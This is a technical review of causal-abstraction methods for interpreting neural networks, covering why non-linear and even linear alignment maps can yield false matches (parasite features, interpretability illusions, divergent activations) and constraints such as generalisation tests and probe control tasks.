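The general proof repeats these steps with real numbers in place of 1 to 4. It first gives every activation that can arise at the layer new coordinates, so that no two activations share a value in any coordinate. This is possible because there are only countably many activations but uncountably many real numbers. Each variable's coordinate then identifies the whole input, which is enough to compute the variable, however complicated it is.

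The spare coordinate stores the base. Without it, swapping every variable would erase the base, and the map could not determine which answer the algorithm would give. With n inputs, m variables in the layer and one spare coordinate, there are nᵐ⁺¹ combinations, of which only n occur naturally. Matching both E₁ and E₂ on four inputs would give 64 combinations, of which 4 occur naturally and 60 are free.

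Each free combination needs its own unused activation that leads to the right answer. The third assumption guarantees one activation for each answer, and continuity guarantees many more. Suppose an activation gives True a probability of 0.6 and False 0.4. Small changes to the activation change these probabilities only slightly, so every activation in some region around it also leads to True. Even a tiny region contains uncountably many activations, and the combinations are countable, so there are always unused activations left. The points left over on both sides can then be paired off to make the map invertible everywhere.

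If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof builds one map per layer, starting with the layer closest to the input. The spare coordinate in each layer encodes the base input and any earlier swaps, so the later variables can be computed from it. This requires different activations to stay different in the next layer, whether they come from real inputs or from edits.

### Do language models keep all the information?

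Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption almost surely holds for a transformer with random initial weights, meaning that it keeps different inputs distinct at every layer, even though its layers contain many steps that can merge different numbers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) extended the result to trained models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*.

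The proof takes any two texts and treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on an extremely thin set of them, much as w² − 1 is zero only at w = 1 and w = −1. The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two texts different final activations. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of landing in the thin set, and so do the weights after any finite number of gradient descent steps. If two texts have different final activations, their activations must also differ at every earlier layer, because the later layers compute the final activations from the earlier ones.

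In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same activation. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's activations by testing candidate words one position at a time. The proof doesn't cover models that round their numbers coarsely or use non-smooth functions such as the ReLU, and it fails if two words have the same vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets all of the proof's conditions.

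The third assumption can fail in principle. Suppose a model's last layer has only one dimension and its three words have the vectors −1, 0 and 1. For a context vector λ, their scores are −λ, 0 and λ, so the middle word can never score higher than both of the others. Real models also have far more words than dimensions, a limitation known as the softmax bottleneck. But Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that found words that can never score highest to be rare in practice.

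Computers also store numbers with limited precision, which the proof ignores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, but a 32-bit number has only about 4 billion values, so a single coordinate could not have a different value for each text. The maps in the language-model experiments had more space, since they used half of a layer's coordinates for a single variable.

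### Non-linear maps on small networks

To find out whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues first repeated Geiger and colleagues' hierarchical equality experiment, again using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. The trained network answered more than 99 per cent of the problems correctly. Sutter and colleagues then trained each alignment map on 1,280,000 swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. The non-linear maps were reversible networks with ten layers.

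With linear maps, IIA again fell substantially by the third layer, whether the algorithm had both equalities or only E₁. It was close to perfect in all three layers for both algorithms when the maps were non-linear.

The third layer might still hold the two equalities separately, in a non-linear code. But non-linear maps also worked on networks that had not learned the task. In a network with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent at the first layer for the algorithm with both equalities, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. As training went on, simpler maps reached higher scores too.

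The map succeeds partly because it can recover the input from the first layer's activation. Sutter and colleagues define this activation as the 16 input numbers multiplied by a 16 × 16 matrix, and a random matrix of this kind is almost always invertible. The map can therefore compute which items are equal, then produce an activation that makes the random later layers give the right answer. It did this on swaps that were not in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

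### When the right algorithm is known

Neither of these tests shows what happens when a network uses one algorithm and researchers test another. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained networks to use a particular algorithm. The task had three pairs of items. The answer was True if the first and second pairs both matched, or if the second and third pairs both matched. Writing p, q and r for whether the first, second and third pairs match, two algorithms give this answer:

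- "And-Or-And" computes the variables (p and q) and (q and r), then answers True if either is True.
- "And-Or" computes the variables q and (p or r), then answers True if both are True.

The two algorithms agree on every input but respond differently to swaps. Suppose no pair matches in the base and all three match in the source. Copying the value of (p and q) from the source into the base changes the first algorithm's answer to True. Copying q leaves the second algorithm's answer False, because (p or r) is still False.

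Sutter and colleagues trained one network to represent the variables of And-Or-And in chosen second-layer neurons, and another to do the same for And-Or. They then froze each network and tested both algorithms on it. The table shows approximate IIA at the second layer with linear maps.

| Network trained to use | And-Or-And | And-Or |
|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| And-Or | 0.65 | 1.00 |

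Linear maps identified the right algorithm each time. With non-linear maps, the gap between the two algorithms' scores almost disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly in the second. This is better evidence against non-linear maps than the results from untrained networks, because a researcher who checked that a network solved its task would still have accepted the wrong algorithm. It also supports linear maps in this case, although training had put the variables in separate neurons, where a linear map can find them most easily.

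### Language models before they learn the task

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango in a bar, and the text then breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The answer is the first name if the order is ABBA, as in the example, and the second if it is ABAB ("Juana gave it to"). Replacing the variable's value with the one from an ABAB source prompt should change the example's answer to "Kristi".

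Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, swapping half the coordinates at the middle layer. They trained each map on a million swaps. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes. They also report an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent in models with random weights.

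IIA was lower in the two small models after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models' activations mostly point in similar directions by the end of training, which would make it harder for a map to extract the necessary information. If so, a model can become harder to match to an algorithm just because its activations for different inputs are harder to tell apart.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The table shows how maps of different complexity performed during its training.

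| Alignment map | IIA |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Close to perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end of training |

During the dip, the model may have been predicting words mostly from their overall frequency, with little influence from the rest of the text.

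The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy, as one would expect if the map revealed a variable that the model was learning to use. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis here, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. The comparison also can't show which algorithm a model uses, because a model that solved the task another way would become just as accurate.

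### Why untrained networks can score so highly

The theorem doesn't predict these results for untrained networks, which violate its fifth assumption. The worked example explains why the violation makes so little difference. A network's own answers determine only the combinations in which the base and the source are the same input. If the network in the example got all four inputs wrong, the map could still be built to give the right answer in the other 12 cases, for an IIA of 75 per cent. With n inputs, n of the n² combinations are natural, so the best possible IIA for a network that is always wrong is

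1 − 1/n.

For 1,000 inputs this is 99.9 per cent. A test that pairs inputs at random will hardly ever choose the same one twice, so its result could easily be 100 per cent. A network can therefore have a high IIA and still fail completely at the task, so researchers have to check its ordinary accuracy separately.

The equality experiments also depart from the theorem because their inputs are lists of real numbers, which form an uncountable set. A small network of this kind could also represent two different inputs identically, although Sutter and colleagues found no such collisions among 1,280,000 random inputs in any of ten repetitions. So besides illustrating the theorem, the experiments provide separate evidence about what trained maps can do.

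### A map that exists may be impossible to learn

The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. The map in the proof is a giant lookup table that depends on exact knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to an extreme form of overfitting. Two almost identical activations can have completely different coordinates, so the table's entries for one set of inputs would not help with new ones.

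The trained maps had limits too. One algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first item and leaves all comparisons until the end, so after a swap it compares the source's first item with the base's second. IIA for this algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests there should be a match.

To investigate the failure, Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on the swaps used for training. It rose above 0.99 with 1,000 training swaps but didn't exceed 0.55 with 1,280,000. The reversible network could evidently memorise the smaller set but not the larger one, which suggests that it was too small to represent the map in the proof.

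They also measured how close together the network placed different inputs. The table shows the smallest distances they found, averaged over ten repetitions.

| | Same values of E₁ and E₂ | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

By the third layer, the closest inputs with the same equalities were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs with different ones. In the input, the ratio was only about two. The network kept every input distinct, as the theorem requires, but made the differences between individual items very small. A map to the equalities could use large differences, but a map to the first item had to magnify tiny ones.

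In practice, non-linear maps matched variables much more easily when the trained network kept them far apart, which partly counters the claim that such maps can match anything. But the failure depended on the size of the map, not on whether the network used the variable, so a larger map might have succeeded. During the first half of the network's training, some maps even partly matched the first item, mostly at the third layer, and the match weakened later.

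### New names and new training runs

In the main experiment on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between training and testing. Even complex maps then failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still reached perfect IIA, and linear maps reached reasonably high IIA. In the main text, Sutter and colleagues describe the failure as if it applied to the learned map in general, but in the appendix they report it only for the untrained model.

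A map for an untrained model probably has to learn, separately for each name, which activation makes the random later layers produce it. This is useless for names outside the map's training data. A trained model already has a general way of turning a name in the text into a prediction, and the map can use it. The perfect score on untrained models is therefore less alarming, because it depended on familiar names.

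The test with new names doesn't show which algorithm the trained model uses. Non-linear maps passed it perfectly on a model that had learned the task, but on the task with three pairs they also matched a trained network to the wrong algorithm. The study didn't test whether a match to the wrong algorithm would hold for new names.

The results also varied across the five versions of the 410-million-parameter model that Sutter and colleagues tested, which differed only in their random seed. One never learned the task. Another learned it, but even complex maps failed to match it to the algorithm. They think the maps were poorly trained. Training may have stopped too early, since the loss for a map on the untrained 31-million-parameter model barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. Because a map can score poorly shortly before it succeeds, a low score with a non-linear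 map is weak evidence that no match exists.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, as linear methods did with the onion representations in small recurrent networks, but if they allow any map, they can match the network to algorithms it doesn't use. Maps of intermediate complexity don't solve the problem, because there is no principled way to decide how complex a map can be. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, a researcher using an eight-layer map would conclude that the variable was present from the start of training, while one using a two-layer map would conclude that it appeared during training.

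This is the old dispute about the complexity of probes. According to Sutter and colleagues, it applies to interventions too, because causal abstraction also needs an assumption about how the network encodes information.

A defender of causal abstraction could reply that any flexible enough method fits noise, which is why scientists test on new data. The failure on unseen names supports this reply. But the maps that scored over 80 per cent on an untrained equality network had already been tested on new swaps, so the defender would also have to say which kinds of new data a false match should fail on.

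Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to choose the kind of map case by case. Researchers who have reason to believe that the features they are looking for are linear may want to use linear maps. Others may have to study how IIA changes with the complexity of the map and report the trade-off.

The first part of this advice needs evidence from outside the alignment. If researchers choose linear maps because they assume representations are linear, a successful match can't confirm that assumption. Probing and steering could provide the evidence, but they can also succeed when the network doesn't use a concept in the way the algorithm requires.

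## Does requiring linear maps prevent false matches?

Linear alignment maps can't match every algorithm to every network, but they can still produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. Under interchange interventions, the pair behaves like a single variable, even though the network never connects the two. They call such a match a parasite feature.

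### Making a verb depend on gender

English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender, so both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" take "is". An absurd algorithm would instead use "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding one neuron to a language model with good English, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. No later part of the model uses this neuron, so adding it doesn't change the model's output for any text.

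Let g be the new neuron, and let n be the number the model uses to choose the verb, plural if positive and singular if negative. The activation (g, n) is then (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman". Now take the linear alignment map

φ(g, n) = (g, n − g).

The map subtracts the first coordinate from the second, and its inverse adds it back. The map turns "man" into (−1, 0) and "woman" into (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 0), which the inverse turns into (1, 1). Since n is positive, the model outputs "are". The opposite swap gives (−1, −3) after the inverse, and the model outputs "is". Gender seems to control the verb only because the inverse adds the change in g to n.

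With any invertible matrix, swapping one coordinate changes the base activation to

h′ = h_b + (rᵀ(h_s − h_b)) w,

where r is the first row of the matrix and w is the first column of its inverse. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). The map reads gender from the source and writes to both gender and number. Forbidding this difference between r and w would have a cost, because overlapping features need different vectors for reading and changing them.

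Linearity still rules out some false matches, such as the one in the previous section's four-input example. That match required the same change to E₁ to have opposite effects on two bases. A parasite feature pushes every base the same way, so it can't produce opposite effects unless the later layers respond to the same push in opposite ways.

### Three conditions for a false match

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable invertible linear map exists under three conditions:

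1. Some direction steers the output. The network gives one answer when the activation is far enough along this direction, and the other answer when it is far enough the opposite way.
2. Some direction separates the inputs into two groups, with a gap between them.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and the inputs within each group are close enough together compared with the gap.

The third condition ensures that a single push can be strong enough for some swaps and weak enough for others. Suppose g is between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine subjects and between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine ones, and n is always −1. The model answers "are" if n is above 0.2 and "is" if n is below −0.2. Let the map write λ units of n for each unit of g.

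A swap from "woman" to "man" raises g by at least 1.8 and must raise n by more than 1.2, so λ must be greater than 0.67. A swap between two feminine subjects changes g by up to 0.2 and must change n by less than 0.8, so λ must be less than 4. Any λ between 0.67 and 4 works, but no value would if g varied much more within each gender.

None of the conditions requires the network to connect the two directions. However, for swaps within a group, the proof shows only that the network's answer doesn't change, which counts as a match only if the answer was already right. The absurd algorithm requires "are" for every woman, but the model outputs "is", and copying one woman's gender into another woman's sentence doesn't change that. With equal numbers of men and women, the map in the example would get only 75 per cent of swaps right. The theorem therefore gives a complete match only for networks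 that already solve the task.

### Gender and verbs in Pythia-1B

Sutter and colleagues tested for parasite features in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A "rotation+linear" map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates. They swapped only the first of the resulting coordinates.

In the experiments, the small matrix could only stretch or shrink the plane along two perpendicular axes, but the read and write directions can still differ. For example, the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) reads along (5, 4), while its inverse writes along (5, −4), about 77 degrees away.

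The first experiment trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B. Swaps between subjects of the same gender were supposed to change nothing, which avoids the problem with the strict algorithm. On 50 held-out pairs, rotation+linear maps affected the verb strongly, and more than rotations alone did.

The stronger effect alone doesn't show that the match is false, since the model could have a real variable that rotations can't isolate. The researchers therefore moved activations to points across the plane of the two stretched coordinates and recorded how the output changed at each point. In this "intervention landscape", masculine and feminine subjects formed separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the output didn't change. The regions that favoured singular or plural verbs lay on either side, along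 the other diagonal, so verb number varied in a direction perpendicular to gender.

When the researchers instead trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement, so that the subject's number controlled the verb's, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced verbs of the same number. The same direction could both separate the inputs and change the output. The perpendicular pattern therefore isn't simply a product of the map.

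The researchers deliberately designed this task around an implausible hypothesis, that gender controls verb number. The result shows that the method can accept such a hypothesis, but not how often it would mislead someone testing a plausible one.

### Carrying a one in Llama 3.1 8B

The second experiment tested the carry in addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. To add 27 and 64, one can add the ones digits to get 11, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. In 18 + 11, the carry is 0, so copying it into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81.

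Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99 per cent of two-digit additions, but researchers using rotations in an earlier benchmark had failed to find a representation of the carry in the model. Sutter and colleagues found that they could use rotation+linear maps to control the tens digit as the algorithm predicts, most successfully at layer 20. A researcher could easily have concluded from this result that the carry had been there all along and that rotations were too limited to find it.

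The landscape again suggested a parasite. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups in a region where the answer didn't change, and the regions that raised or lowered the answer by 10 lay in a perpendicular direction. The model evidently didn't need the two-dimensional subspace for addition, because accuracy was still 98.8 per cent after the researchers removed it from the activation, compared with 99.1 per cent normally and an average of 99.12 per cent after removing random two-dimensional subspaces.

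They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. For every whole number from 1 to 9, the swaps worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Carrying a one never changes a sum by 3, so these features are parasitic. Success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a carry variable. But success with the other amounts doesn't rule out a carry variable, because a map could also join a real one to an unrelated direction that changes the answer by 3.

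A parasite feature is supposed to join "causally independent" directions, but Sutter and colleagues define the term only informally. They suggest two signs of independence: the concepts are unrelated in the data, or moving along the first direction doesn't affect where the second changes the output. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first criterion, but the carry and the tens digit don't, because carrying a one changes the tens digit. The case against the carry feature therefore depends on how the model behaves inside the subspace and without it.

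The paper acknowledges that the removal test is not conclusive, because networks can compensate for missing parts. A model that stored the carry in two places could lose one copy and still add correctly. The 0.3-point drop was also somewhat larger than the random removals would suggest, since their standard deviation was 0.13 points. Even if this match is false, the model could represent the carry non-linearly elsewhere.

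Other false features were easy to find. In sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", a map made Llama's choice between positive and negative sentiment depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. Swaps made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

### Rotations can fail too

Rotations read and write along the same direction, so they can't amplify a small difference between the inputs. In the first example, a rotation could use the direction halfway between g and n, which is (1, 1) divided by √2. Replacing the component of "man" (−1, −1) along this direction with that of "woman" (1, −1) gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between singular and plural. If g were −2 for men and +2 for women, the same swap would give (0, 1), and the model would output "are".

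Sutter and colleagues prove that a rotation can find a parasite feature under stricter conditions. The inputs must lie further from zero along the separating direction than they ever do along the steering direction, and the difference must exceed the steering threshold. Each group must also vary little along both directions. The published construction subtracts the two directions, which would push the output the wrong way, but adding them makes the argument work.

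The results for other models suggest that this problem also occurs in practice. The table shows how many times more likely the intended verb form became, relative to the other form, when gender was made to control it. Each figure is for the best layer.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation+linear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 | 17 |

In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the more flexible maps. The researchers didn't establish whether these rotations had found parasites, but the task has no genuine variable to find.

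### Interpretability illusions

An earlier dispute concerned a similar kind of false match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes x to the output. Yet a swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, produces exactly the source's output. With x = 1 in the base and 5 in the source, the swap gives h = (3, 2, 1), so y = 4 + 1 = 5. This happens because the swap uses the variation in the disconnected unit to make the dormant unit nonzero.

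Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. They trained one direction in the hidden units of the layer 8 feed-forward block, and another in the residual stream after it, to represent which of the two names came first. The table shows the percentage of the correct name's log-odds lead that each swap removed, where 100 per cent means a tie, and how often the model's answer changed.

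| Part swapped | Lead removed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in hidden units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the hidden units, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the block's output. Swapping all the hidden units together slightly favored the correct name. The block has many directions that can't influence its output because it turns 3,072 hidden units into only 768 numbers. The researchers still found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

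One could argue instead that the block really contains two representations of name order that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, partly because their theory predicts such directions in almost any feed-forward block between two communicating parts of a network. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where later layers cannot bypass the activation.

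In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for illusions can reject genuine features. When they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction in the three-unit network, its effect fell to 20 per cent, although this unit does carry the number.

This calculation uses the shortened direction left after the removal. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, preserves the whole effect of both the third unit and the illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the genuine one. Either way, the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network, so the objection holds even though the 20 per cent figure depends on the scaling.

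Wu and colleagues also regard finding a direction that changes only 4 per cent of answers as a failed search, not an illusion. GPT-2 solves over 90 per cent of these problems, and when they repeated the experiment, the directions they found changed the answer 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream but only 4 per cent of the time in the hidden units. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing nearly half of the lead through one component is a substantial effect, because several components usually contribute to an answer.

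A third objection concerns an experiment in which a trained direction changed a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way could just be replacing one answer with another, and would probably fail on new facts.

Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine may have an exaggerated effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) notes that it had a larger effect than swapping the whole residual stream, which already contains everything the direction could have copied. The paper treats the excess as an effect that the network doesn't itself produce.

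Parasite features can occur without a disconnected direction. Gender affects many of a language model's predictions, such as its choice of "he" or "she", so its direction is connected to the output. The direction for verb number isn't dormant, because it varies whenever the subject changes from singular to plural. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat interpretability illusions as a special case of parasite features. They object that the network doesn't connect the two directions, and this objection applies whether or not disconnected parts are acceptable.

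### Activations the network never produces

A swap can also mislead by producing an activation that no real input would. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that making every possible swap of coordinates produces some activations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates. It also found such activations in practice with mean-difference steering, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS.

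Whether a departure matters depends on how the later layers respond. It is harmless to most claims about the output if they ignore the change. But it can also activate a hidden pathway, as in the paper's example of a network with a unit that computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit is zero for all four. Subtracting the class B mean from the class A mean gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit rises to 0.5, which alone makes the network answer A. The intervention therefore produces the expected answer through a unit that plays no part in the network's answers on natural activations.

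Such a change can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the edited activation gives class A in some contexts, but in others it gives an unrelated class C that those contexts wouldn't naturally lead to. Testing every possible context would be impossible.

The paper reduces the problem by penalizing alignment maps during training when edited activations stray from the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to their natural range without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. Hidden pathways could still remain.

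Parasite features can pass even a perfect check for unnatural activations. In the first example, the swap changed "man" from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which is the activation for "women", a feminine plural subject. The model often produces this activation, but not for a sentence about one man.

### Several algorithms for one network

A network can also match more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or, which can be done with simple logic in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is true.

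Both candidate algorithms tested on this network matched it perfectly. Their variables could be in different places in the network, which gave 159 perfect matches in total. The search used only groups of whole neurons, so even ruling out rotations doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

The median number of matches rose from 8 to about 3,700 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of matches, but only up to four tasks. These are tiny networks with true-or-false inputs, so the counts are weak evidence about language models, but a claim that the problem disappears in larger models would still need an argument.

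The table compares this problem with the other three.

| Problem | Why a successful swap can mislead | Can the edited activation be natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite feature | The map joins directions that the network uses separately | Yes |
| Interpretability illusion | The map joins a disconnected direction to a dormant one | No, because the dormant direction normally doesn't vary |
| Divergent activation | Later layers respond in a way they never do on real inputs | No, by definition |
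| Several matching algorithms | Other algorithms or locations pass the same test | Yes |

Finding only one match wouldn't rule out a parasite feature, because that match could be false. Conversely, a network could match two algorithms without any unnatural activations.

How much this matters depends on what researchers want from a match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control a network, and that Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds. A parasite feature can also be useful for control, since it does change the verb, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why a model chose "are".

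## What other constraints could make a match informative?

Philosophers discussed the problem of matches that are too easy to find long before anyone trained an alignment map. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves through a fixed set of states. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. If they were right, saying that a brain carries out a computation would be true but uninformative, because a wall would carry it out too. Replies to Putnam and Searle, and later work on probes, suggest restrictions on a match other than linearity. A useful restriction would exclude lookup tables and parasite features but keep real non-linear codes, such as onion representations.

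### Triviality arguments and causal structure

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes Putnam's construction as relabeling physical states after the fact. Suppose a wall warms from 20.1 to 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees while a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we call the first and third temperatures A and the other two B, the wall has gone through the same states as the machine. The paper answers that a wall doesn't produce independent outputs in response to different inputs, since each of its states largely determines the next. This answer excludes walls but not neural networks, which do respond differently to different inputs.

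David Chalmers replied that the match must also preserve causal structure. In his account, which Geiger and colleagues take as their starting point, a machine's state has several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this test because it has no separate parts that would have changed in the right way if one component had been different.

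Constructive abstraction places much the same requirement on a network. If the parts must be sets of neurons, Chalmers's reply still works, but this restriction also excludes variables that a simple rotation would reveal. If the parts can be coordinates under any invertible map, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that a network can meet the requirement for almost any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a stronger triviality argument that plausibly applies to all earlier causal accounts of what it means to implement a computation.

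They also describe a small circuit that shows the problem without a lookup table. It solves the hierarchical equality task. Writing True as +1 and False as −1, the circuit has two hidden values:

d₁ = whether the first pair matches,
d₂ = the final answer, computed directly from all four items.

The output copies d₂, and nothing uses d₁. Now take the alignment map φ(d₁, d₂) = (d₁, d₁d₂). The answer is the product of the two equalities, so d₁d₂ is +1 exactly when the second pair matches, and the new coordinates are E₁ and E₂. If both are +1 and we change E₁ to −1, the inverse map returns (−1, −1) and the circuit answers False, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, although the circuit never computes the second equality and never uses the first. (No linear map could do this, because the same change to d₁ sometimes has to lower d₂ and sometimes raise it.)

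### Generalisation as the test

Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit implements the algorithm. The match gives complete control over the circuit, and researchers can change one variable while the other stays fixed. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. The match would be hard to improve on if researchers only wanted to explain a fixed set of behaviours in one network at one moment. Usually, though, they want to know what the network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and the task itself is often open-ended.

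A child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces by using the general algorithm should also solve it with shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. Failure would suggest that the supposed variable for "same" covered only faces. Researchers can test a network similarly by finding the variables with one kind of input and using them to predict its behaviour on another. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate causal variables and found that this helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

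Lookup tables should fail this test, just as the maps for untrained language models failed on unseen names. The test does not exclude non-linear codes that the network actually uses. Parasite features are harder to exclude, because the maps for gender and for the carry also worked on held-out inputs. The circuit above would also pass, because multiplying d₁ by d₂ gives the second equality for any items the circuit handles correctly.

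Further training might show whether a network really uses E₂. If it does, training it to compare arrows in the second pair when the first pair matches should also help when the first pair differs. A circuit that computes the answer in one step could learn to answer correctly when the first pair matches without improving when it differs. This is a more demanding test than new inputs, but researchers would still have to decide which kinds of training to try. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system and between tasks.

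### An abstraction that names the wrong cause

One objection to causal theories of interpretability is that an abstraction can get the mechanism wrong even on the inputs where it fits perfectly. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. One hidden unit, x₃, copies x₁, and the output copies x₃. Another hidden unit copies x₂, but nothing uses it. Researchers test the network only on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

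The proposed algorithm has three variables in a chain, y₁ → y₂ → y₃, matched to x₂, x₃ and the output. The values agree on both inputs, and setting x₃ to 0 or 1 changes the output just as setting y₂ changes y₃. So the abstraction passes, but it wrongly represents x₂ as the cause of the output. On the input (1, 0), it predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

A defender can reply that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. However well an abstraction fits the tested inputs, another network could behave identically on those inputs and differently on others. The abstraction should therefore state its assumption, x₁ = x₂. Such conditional explanations are useful because networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all inputs and fail on a few unusual ones.

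Stating the condition corrects the predictions but not the account of the mechanism, because even on (1, 1), x₁ produces the output and x₂ does not. The practical remedy is to vary separately the inputs that normally change together. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) shows the effect in a task with images of digits. When the colour of the ink always agreed with the digit's size in the training data, the intended abstraction mispredicted 52 per cent of a set of low-cost interventions on the trained networks. The paper proves that no amount of observation would solve this, because for any abstraction an observer chose, some network consistent with the observations would make it wrong at least 36 per cent of the time. When one digit in ten had the other ink colour, the error fell to 3 per cent as observations accumulated.

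### Control tasks

The dispute over how powerful a probe should be produced several remedies. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined

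selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

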